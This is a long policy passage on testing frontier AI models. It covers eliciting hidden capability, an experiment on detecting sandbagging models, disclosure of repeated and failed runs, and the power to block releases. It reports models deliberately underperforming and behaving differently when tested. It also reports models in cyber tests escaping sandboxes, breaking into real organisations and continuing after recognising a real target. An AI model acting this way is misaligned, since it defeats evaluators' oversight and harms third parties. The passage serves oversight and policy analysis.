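Fine-tuning isn't always the strongest method either. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared several methods on small models that hid a skill in different ways. One model had a password. For the other, the researchers used circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing. These are the accuracies after elicitation:

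| Method | Model with a password | Model with circuit-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 27% |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57% | 61% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28% | 58% |

A team that relied on fine-tuning would have found only about half of what simple prompting found in the first model, and one that relied on solved examples would have similarly underestimated the second. The fine-tuning results for the first model also varied widely between runs, so a single run could have been very misleading. Testers who don't know why a model might be underperforming should therefore try several methods and use the highest score.

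### Models that hold back

Sandbagging is when a model performs below its ability on a test. A developer could deliberately train a model to do this, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from inspectors, or could cause it by accident if an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge only suppressed it. A more capable model might also hold back to pursue a goal it picked up in training. Taylor and colleagues at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic cite evidence that leading models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it.

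Researchers set up a game to find out whether testers could catch a sandbagging model. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and a second team had to work out which models were sandbagging. To mislead the second team, the first also gave harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

The second team spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying prompts and examining their internal activity. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones as sandbagging. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, it judged only two of the five correctly.

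Recovering a hidden skill was easier than proving that a model had hidden it. Training a sandbagging model on one correct answer from a test restored its full hidden performance on that test every time. But models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging. One sandbagging model even gained about 35 points on a test where it had been hiding only 13.

For a release decision, the score a model reaches after better elicitation matters more than the reason its first score was low. If fine-tuning raises a model's score from 35 to 70 and the threshold is 60, the model has crossed the threshold, whether it was sandbagging or the first testers were careless. The reason still matters for deciding how far to trust the model, or its developer, on other tests.

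Easier kinds of training didn't work in the game. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests recovered none of the hidden performance, although it had worked in some earlier studies. Training on one test didn't help with another when a model was sandbagging only on the second. Testers therefore need good examples from the test they are worried about, but perhaps nobody can write such examples for open-ended work like research.

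Taylor and colleagues also warn that their models may have been easy cases. They trained the models to underperform by habit. A model that decided for itself when to underperform might be easier to catch, because its written reasoning could reveal what it was doing, or it might resist the training meant to bring out its skills.

### How sure testers can be

No test can rule out every possible method, but testers can get some checkable evidence about the methods that opponents will have.

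One way to measure part of the false-pass rate is to use positive controls, in which some of the company's staff hide a known skill in a model, and see how often the testers find it. By the rule of three, the testers would have to find about 60 hidden skills in a row to be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5%. Taylor and colleagues built ten models for a practice round and the main game together, only four of which were sandbagging, and they say they can't offer statistical guarantees. Even a perfect record would apply only to skills hidden in similar ways.

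A company can also leave a safety margin. The horizon AISI measured for leading models grew sevenfold when the token budget grew twentyfold. If a company is worried about models that can do 40-hour tasks but can afford only the smaller budget, it might treat a measured horizon of more than five hours as crossing the threshold. This works when past gains are a good guide to future ones, but no reasonable margin would have covered GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 100%.

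Margins also become harder to keep as models improve. Around the start of 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, predicted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". He was roughly right about some models and some dangers, since developers now release models that they know or suspect would be dangerous without safeguards. Some tests are also now too easy to show how much margin is left. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in one of its cyber suites, even with the small token budget.

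Outside replication is the most practical check. A second team using its own methods can expose weak elicitation in a few weeks, as METR did when it got a higher score for Claude 3.6 Sonnet than Anthropic had. If the second team tries hard with different prompts and agent software and still gets the same low score, the original result becomes more credible.

All these checks assume that people understand the dangerous task well enough to recognise success at it. Fine-tuning needs examples, and nobody can write examples of an attack that no human has thought of. Testers can't plant a skill they don't know how to produce, and a second team of humans doesn't help if the skill is beyond both teams.

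The standard itself also fails when the worry is about a model acting on its own. Testers can hope to get more out of a model than a criminal with $50,000 could, but they have much less reason to think they can get more out of it than the model could by itself.

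## Disclosure of failed and repeated tests

Suppose Birch announces that its new model scored 35, and a former employee later reveals three earlier runs with scores of 66, 71 and 63. The announcement was accurate, but readers thought 35 was the only score, when it was the lowest of four.

A company that wants people to rely on a pass also has to disclose whatever counts against it:

- any run in which the model reached the threshold
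- a near miss
- a test that broke, or that the testers abandoned
- an earlier version of the model that reached the threshold
- harm that the model did to anyone during testing

A model that scores 57 against a threshold of 60 has passed, but slightly better prompts might raise its score above 60. A reader who sees only "pass" can't tell this model from one that scored 20.

Testers often find a fault in their software after a run, and they should discard any results the fault has spoiled. But people look harder for faults in results they dislike. If Birch's staff check every run that scores above 60 and none that scores below it, they will remove faults that raised scores and leave in those that lowered them. So even when Birch has a good reason to discard a run, it should publish the reason and the score.

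If an early version of a model scored 70 and the finished model scores 40, either the company removed the skill or later training only hid it. A reader who knows the earlier score will want to see how the finished model scores after testers fine-tune it on the task, since fine-tuning often brings back a hidden skill.

Harm during testing matters because it is evidence of what a model can do outside the test. If a model breaks into a real company's systems, it can break into at least some real systems, regardless of its score.

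### Four runs and one pass

Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of wrongly passing each run of a test, and the runs are independent. Over four runs, it has about a 76% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.7⁴). Over ten runs, the chance is about 97%.

How much this matters depends on what readers know. Suppose also that safe models pass 95% of runs, and that there was a 10% chance of danger before the test:

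| What the reader knows | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| It passed its only run | 3.4% |
| It passed at least one of four runs | 7.8% |
| It passed all four runs | 0.1% |
| It passed one run and reached the threshold in three | 99% |

The last figure is so high because a safe model would hardly ever reach the threshold three times. If Birch publishes only its one pass, readers will think the first row applies when the last one does.

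Real runs are rarely independent. A model that misreads the instructions once will probably misread them again, and if every run gave the same result, retesting would leave the false-pass rate at 30%. Retesting helps a company most when the company changes something each time, such as the prompts, the grader or the selection of questions, because each change gives the model a new chance to pass.

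Running a test many times is good practice if the company decides beforehand how many runs it will do and how it will combine the scores, and then reports every run. Repeated runs show how much the scores vary, and testers looking for danger can act on the highest score.

### Repairing a model and testing it again

Sometimes a company should test again after a bad result. Suppose Cedar's model scores 70. Engineers remove the virology papers from the training data and train a new model, which scores 30. This is what people hope a developer will do. If the 70 counted against every later model, Cedar would have less reason to fix the problem.

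An outsider who sees a bad score, a change and then a good score can't tell whether the change fixed anything, because Birch could produce the same sequence by making a trivial change before each new attempt. Making ten small repairs and testing after each one is not very different from running the test ten times on one model.

A record can distinguish the two if the company enters each run before it starts. The entry should identify the model and test versions, the prompts and tools, and the number of attempts allowed. Afterwards, the testers add the score or their reason for stopping early. Between runs, the engineers write down what they changed and why they expected the change to remove the skill. An outsider should hold a dated copy so that nobody can delete the bad runs later.

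Cedar can then retest its old model alongside the new one, under identical conditions. If the old model now passes too, the repair didn't produce the pass, and Cedar has either been lucky or changed the test. The questions should also be new to the engineers, who might otherwise have trained the model to do badly on those questions without removing the skill.

### What journals left out about antidepressants

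It is hard to measure how often AI developers leave out bad runs, because outsiders don't have a full list of the runs. Medical researchers have such a list for new drugs. A company seeking US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for a drug must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the agency, so anyone can compare the FDA's files with the trials published in journals.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues examined FDA records of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive and 36 negative or questionable.

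Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials. They never published 22 of the other 36, and they published 11 in a form that, in the researchers' opinion, made the outcome look positive. Only 3 were published as not positive. A doctor who read the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) seemed successful. In the FDA's files, the success rate was 51%. The drugs also looked 32% more effective in the published trials than in the full set.

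*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which covers the same 74 trials and 31 newer ones, found ten negative trials that were reported as positive when published. The published articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one, but did not invent data.

Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies hadn't submitted the missing trials or journals had rejected them. So the study measures how far the public record differed from the full one, not how many people set out to deceive.

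The gap later narrowed. In an update, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) looked at 30 trials of four newer drugs. Published reports matched the FDA's conclusions for all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 others (47%). For the older drugs, the second figure was 11% by the update's count and 8% by the 2008 figures. New rules introduced between the two groups of drugs required researchers to register trials and report results, but the sample is too small to show that the rules caused the change.

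Vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, is a real example of Birch's four runs. Its makers reported seven trials to the FDA, two positive and five negative. Journals published only the two positive trials.

AI developers have more opportunity than drug companies to repeat tests without telling anyone. A drug trial takes years and hundreds of patients, whereas an AI developer can repeat many tests in an afternoon.

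### What AI developers report

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. They chose these reports, all from spring 2025, because they were among the most detailed available.

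Of 23 criteria, at least one report fully met 8 and partly met another 8, and no report met the remaining 7. None gave an example question, fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or stated what results would have changed the conclusion. These counts combine the best practice across all the reports, which did much worse on individual tests. For example, Gemini's report at least partly met no more than 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any one test.

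One of their examples shows how reporting only one version of a test can hide an improvement. On a multiple-choice test of virology troubleshooting, OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59%, so the newer model seemed no better. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version that requires the model to pick every correct answer. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI wasn't hiding a result it already had. But a company that had both results could report only the one it preferred.

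The STREAM checklist includes how many runs the testers did and whether anyone disagreed about the results. It doesn't include abandoned tests or earlier versions that did worse, so a company could satisfy the whole checklist without disclosing them. Reed and colleagues thought reports were becoming more detailed over time, and three reports from one spring can't show what companies do now.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, by developers and outside evaluators. It scored each report 0, 1 or 2 on nine kinds of information, and the average was 0.86. Reports did reasonably well on what the testers had tested (1.25) and how (1.15), but badly on the access and resources the testers had (0.35). They did worst on integrity (0.15), which covers how the testers were chosen and who paid them. Only three of the 20 reports scored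 above zero there.

These scores measure reporting, not the quality of the tests. A report that states that nobody reviewed its methods, and explains why, gets full marks for review. This is the right incentive because readers can allow for a weakness that testers disclose.

The poor score on access matters most for capability tests. Thirteen reports did not disclose whether the testers had a version without safeguards or how much computing time they could use. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a model lacks a skill or refused to show it.

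Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies rarely tested their models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. For Gemini 1.5, Google reported only tests with safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without explaining how often it still refused. Meta publicly described its weapons tests for Llama 3.1 in one sentence, without making clear which version it had tested.

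To show why capability and refusal results both matter, Bowen and colleagues gave four models about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused, and then 39 openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but got only 45% of the chemistry questions right. Anyone who saw only the refusals would have thought Gemini and o1 equally safe, although o1 would have been much more useful to someone who got past its safeguards.

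An inability argument needs only the results of tests run without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues reply that a company should still learn whether its safeguards work before it builds a model that needs them, which is a good reason to test both with and without safeguards.

### Two disclosures of the same fault

In 2026 a fault in tests run by the evaluator Irregular affected several AI companies, so their disclosures of it can be compared. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises in which models had to break into fictional companies. The models had internet access when they should not have, and some broke into real organisations.

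On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

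The account includes embarrassing details. Claude Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and several hundred rows of a real company's data, and continued after identifying the system as real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it realised what it had done. Anthropic named the released models, admitted that neither it nor Irregular had watched the tests closely enough, and was arranging for METR to review all the records.

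Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials found online in the other two. Irregular says it notified the relevant AI developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

Google had told the three companies and federal authorities, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*. Google saw no need to tell the public, because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. Google didn't name the model but said it wasn't the newest one.

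Google's reason is a poor one for staying silent about a capability test, because Gemini got into protected systems before it stopped. The reason is fair as a point about Gemini's behaviour, which was better than that of Opus 4.7. Because Google didn't name the model, nobody outside the company can check whether a release decision took these events into account.

The incidents could also have distorted the scores. In four of Anthropic's runs, Claude had trouble reaching its simulated target and attacked a real company instead. If the testers counted those runs as failures to find the hidden string, the broken test lowered Claude's hacking score and made it look less dangerous than it is, even though it was reading a real company's database.

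Disclosure also helped other companies find the same problem. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic then told Irregular. OpenAI reports that Irregular notified it of a similar incident two days later, on 29 July. If Anthropic had kept quiet, the others might have taken much longer to find out.

Companies can still disagree about how many failures there were. The Record reports that Irregular described the disclosed cases as "not materially separate incidents" because they came from one evaluation scenario. A critic, Woodward, replied that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". For the purpose of disclosure, he was right, because readers need to know how many runs went wrong and how many organisations were harmed, as well as the common cause. Anthropic's account gives all three.

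### What California and New York require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to publish a report before releasing a new model. Large developers must summarize in it their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and what outsiders contributed, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains. They also must not lie about those risks, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, and every three months they must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models.

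A summary of results can be accurate and still omit three bad runs. Leaving them out might not count as a lie under the law.

According to Brookings, developers also have to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. But another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), notes that losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-ins by Claude and Gemini injured nobody, so that part of the definition wouldn't cover them.

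New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority such as the police, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). According to IRMI, the report must give the incident's date, a short description, the reason it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The duty applies to developers of any size.

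These laws were written mainly for disasters, and a near miss in a test isn't one. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and others on how to apply SB 53, says California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Reports made under either incident rule wouldn't show that a model had passed on its fourth attempt.

### Attackers, rivals and candour

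Some details would help attackers. If Birch published the prompt that raised its model's score from 35 to 71, attackers could use it too. Rivals could also learn from a full record, because good prompts and agent software are expensive to develop.

Most of what readers need is less sensitive. Birch could publish the number of runs, their dates and how many reached the threshold without explaining how to repeat them. Attackers would still learn from these figures that the model has the skill, but the model hasn't passed if its release is safe only while they don't know that.

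The complaint that companies are punished for disclosing their mistakes is harder to answer. Anthropic publicly described its mistakes in detail, while Google avoided attention for about seven weeks by saying nothing. A company that never reviewed its records would do even better, because it would have no incidents to report.

Regulators could reduce this problem by making every developer report how much it checked as well as what it found. Anthropic's figure of 141,006 runs is useful because it shows how much the company checked. Regulators could also treat concealing a failure as much worse than having one. People who expect failures don't have to overreact to them. For example, the FDA saw all seven vilazodone trials, including the five negative ones, and still approved the drug.

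Companies can share sensitive details with fewer people. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies publish as much as they safely can and give the rest to an independent third party, which would publicly confirm that the testers had followed good practice. Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies send their full methods and results to a government institute, which would write the public summary. The second arrangement gives a company less chance to describe its results in flattering terms, but the institute would need enough staff to write a summary for every release.

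Under either arrangement, the summary should say how many runs the testers did, which versions they used, how many runs reached the threshold, which tests they abandoned and why, and whether the model harmed anyone. The evaluator would then confirm that the summary matches the full record.

Where security requires it, Bowen and colleagues would let companies state only whether a model crossed each threshold, without giving exact scores. That would hide near misses from the public, so the evaluator should at least confirm that the model was well below the threshold.

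An evaluator can confirm only the runs it has seen, so it needs access to the computer logs. A company that hides a bad run from the public could also leave it out of the file it sends the evaluator. The evaluator also shouldn't be the organization whose own tests went wrong, because that organization has a reputation to protect, as Irregular did when it argued that many break-ins amounted to one incident.

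Someone also has to compare the public account of the tests with the full record. The FDA had the results of all 74 antidepressant trials, but doctors still read a misleading version of them in the journals.

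## Independent authority to block a release

The FDA reviews the results of drug trials and can refuse to let a company sell the drug. Outside evaluators of AI models sometimes find results that worry them, but hardly any of them can block a release.

People who ask for "independent oversight" of AI are usually asking for two things. One is independence, which means that the developer can't bend the evaluator's findings. It depends on who pays the evaluator, whether the evaluator can see what it needs, whether it can publish without the developer's approval, and whether its staff can reach an unwelcome judgement without suffering for it. The other is authority, which is what the evaluator can do with a finding:

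- advise the developer
- publish the finding
- delay the release, for example until the developer runs more tests
- veto a release that would otherwise go ahead
- license a release that would otherwise have to wait

A veto and a licence differ most when the reviewer is slow or unsure. Under a veto, the model comes out in the meantime.

### Independence without authority, and the reverse

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 without payment, and OpenAI let it read the model's written reasoning. But METR had no authority over the release, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR warned readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

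The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators that includes METR, has since published a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Meeting those conditions doesn't give an evaluator the power to stop a developer from releasing a model it warned about. The UK's AI Security Institute has public funding and some of the best testers, but it depends on developers for early access to their models, and no law lets it block a release either.

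Some members of Congress have considered writing this arrangement into law. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have required large developers to undergo audits by licensed outside organisations every six months. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* praises the draft but calls it a "visibility" bill and not a "control" bill, because it would not stop a developer from deploying a model after a bad audit.

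Authority without independence is just as common. The executives who approve releases at OpenAI and Anthropic can stop any model, but they are also responsible for their company's revenue.

### Whether a company's own veto is enough

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It shelved the model in September because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. A company's own tests can therefore lead it to stop a release, even of a flagship model with a launch date.

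Outsiders can't tell whether that refusal was binding, since OpenAI's leaders may have agreed with it. No public rule had required OpenAI to stop or specified what results the next model needed before the company could continue. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can, on paper, overrule the company's executives and halt a release under agreements made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent but not on the board of the company that sells the models. This is much better than leaving the decision to the chief executive. But the committee is part of OpenAI and relies on OpenAI's staff for its evidence, so it isn't independent enough for a sceptical outsider to be reassured when it doesn't block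 a release.

Anthropic's delays in November raise the same difficulty, because Anthropic chose them and can end them. Amodei doesn't seem to think such choices are enough either. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that his essay of 30 November also outlined a law under which independent testers would examine models and the government could block unsafe ones. He wanted evaluators to have "employee-like access" inside companies, and perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

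Letting a company with a good record keep its own veto until it misuses it would be reasonable if the misuse were visible and reversible. But a dangerous release might be the first sign that the veto had failed, and most of the people harmed would have no connection to the company.

### Powers that exist in December 2026

The European Commission has the clearest legal power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

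The Commission has a veto, but developers don't need its approval before release, so a dangerous model could be on sale for some time before the Commission tests it. The Commission also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June, set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes a clause stating that nothing in that section of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

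Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted them within a few weeks (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A bipartisan group in Congress wrote to ask what "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" the department had used (Office of Rep. Liccardo). In August, five Democratic senators complained about opaque standards and unpredictable oversight (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

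By 13 October the administration still hadn't published its review framework. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the system "de facto" licensing and notes that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it. The Center for American Progress also argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one.

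The order's clause and the critics' description can both be accurate. The order creates no legal duty to get approval. But a company that has seen the government restrict a rival's model, and thinks it might do so again, has a strong reason to wait for informal approval before releasing its own. The government then has something close to authority to block a release, without a public rule for when it will use that authority.

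In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House later gave developers until 31 December to hire those auditors. If a developer chooses its auditor, pays it and can replace it, the auditor is not fully independent and has only the authority the developer gives it.

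States have gone further on audits than on blocking releases. In *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the new rules, Tam reports that Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. Like the reporting duties in California and New York, these audits will give people more information about what a company did. But an annual audit will often arrive after several models have come out.

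### What the bills before Congress would change

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By early December, three other bills had become the main proposals. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three would override stronger state laws.

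Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Rep. Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Anthropic has also shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. The law firm Baker Botts describes that draft in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

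A company can normally challenge a federal agency's final decision in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the three congressional bills would allow at least that kind of appeal unless Congress ruled it out.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block | By what standard | With what appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose approval a model needs before release | Evaluations that the regulator establishes | Ordinary court review |
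| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or public use | The Commerce Secretary | Safety standards set by the government, plus emergency orders for serious and immediate danger | Ordinary court review; the sponsors also promise due process |
| FRONTIER | Independent verification organisations licensed by the government | The Commerce Secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" in the July version; no binding federal safety standards | Ordinary court review |
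| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge in Washington, and only if the department asks | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people | The company can argue its case before any block |

MONITOR is the only one of the four that would require a licence. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They judge SAFE AI the strongest overall, partly because the government would do the testing and partly because the law would cover models that a company uses only internally. That coverage would matter if a company never sold its most capable model.

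In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs justifies the bill by saying that "no industry gets to police itself". The bill's emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 in less than eleven weeks. At that pace, it could release about seven more models before most of the bill took effect.

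FRONTIER relies more on penalties. The July version would impose up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking its transparency rules, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A single continuing violation would therefore cost up to $365 million a year, which some of these companies could easily pay. A fine can effectively block a release only if it exceeds what the release would earn. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a company defying a suspension could also face criminal penalties, which executives can't treat as a business expense.

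Anthropic's draft is the narrowest. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused deaths or damage on the required scale. But the standard concerns future risk, so the lack of such an incident wouldn't by itself prevent a block.

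The term "near-term" in Anthropic's draft bill could prevent the government from blocking a release. Suppose a model adds a 1% chance per year of an attack that kills 5,000 people. The expected loss is 50 lives a year, but the company's lawyers could argue that no particular attack is about to happen, and they might win. The draft also puts the burden of proof on the government, because the department would have to show a judge that the model was dangerous. Anthropic's own 2025 policy instead treated a model as dangerous unless the company could show that it wasn't.

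Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, emphasized that this draft is weaker than the proposals in Amodei's November essay. He agreed with many of those proposals, but said that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions", and that this draft was the only federal bill it had supported. Bullock also quoted Amodei's promise to make such legislation one of his top priorities, but predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong bills. Anthropic can settle the argument fairly easily by publicly backing a bill with a broader power to block releases.

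A power to block also has to cover the right events. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. But the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it. FRONTIER's July text avoids part of this problem by counting any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*.

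### Lessons from drugs and aircraft

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. By law, the company could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. Neither she nor anyone else at the FDA knew that thalidomide caused severe birth defects until doctors abroad made the connection late in 1961. By then the drug had affected thousands of children in other countries.

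Kelsey could keep the drug off the market without proving it dangerous, because she could find the company's evidence of safety insufficient. Congress strengthened that power in 1962 by requiring the FDA to approve a drug before it was sold, so a company could no longer start selling one just because the agency had missed a deadline.

OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI law would require a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, but would let a developer ship the model once a deadline had passed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines the blueprint and concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the capacity to keep up with testing.

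Suppose CAISI finished 60% of its reviews on time and wrongly passed 5% of the dangerous models it reviewed. If the other 40% of models could ship unreviewed, about 43% of dangerous models would reach the market (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05). If every model had to wait for its review, 5% would.

Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define because developers keep changing a model and others build on it. Nobody understands the possible harms well enough to estimate their probabilities reliably, and the harms can spread far beyond the person using the product. Carpenter and Ezell expect that better testing methods, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, will help with some of these problems.

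Those are good reasons to design an AI licence differently, but weaker reasons to let a release go ahead by default, because a reviewer's power to delay it is more useful when the harm is uncertain.

Aircraft regulation shows how authority can fail even when it is legally complete. No airliner can carry passengers in the United States without certification from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But the FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, because it doesn't have enough engineers to do it all.

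For the 737 MAX, these employees were on Boeing's payroll. During development, Boeing changed a flight-control program called MCAS so that it could push the aircraft's nose down further than originally designed. Key FAA officials didn't fully understand the change. The program could act on a false reading from a single sensor, and it contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

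The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft at any point before it entered service, but it lacked independent access to the facts that would have given it a reason to refuse. In 2020 Congress tightened the system, partly by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf.

Delegation can be reasonable, because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. AI developers will likewise know their own systems best for a long time. But a regulator that relies on their knowledge has to be able to check it. This is the best argument for putting government evaluators inside AI companies and not letting the companies employ them.

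### Power without published criteria

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries more that the government can block any model for any reason than that it might be unable to block one. It says the executive branch can now call a model unfit for release without a specific statute, fixed criteria, published reasons or an appeal. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, has suggested that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate". Cato fears that a president could punish a company for producing a model he considers too "woke" or biased, which would threaten free speech.

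The lack of an appeal depends partly on which law the government uses. The main export control statute exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its usual provisions for judicial review, although a company could still bring a constitutional claim. A regulator acting under MONITOR or SAFE AI would normally have to defend its reasons in court.

Cato's complaint is right about the present system, and it has a consequence that Cato doesn't draw. If officials can hold back a model because its maker has been uncooperative, they can also approve one because its maker has been helpful. Outsiders then couldn't treat the government's approval as evidence that the model was safe.

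The remedy is to hold the government to the same rules as a developer. It should fix its threshold before seeing the model's score, publish as much of its reasoning as security allows, and let a court review the decision. Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) calls for something close to this, a statutory framework that is "public, durable, and technically grounded" and still lets the government act quickly on genuine risks.

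There should be a rule for whether a model can stay on the market while an appeal is pending. If it can, the harm may occur before the judge rules, and if anyone can download the model, a later ruling can't recall the copies. But a wrongly accused company loses sales while its model is off the market. An interim block with a short deadline for the court would limit both the harm and the lost sales.

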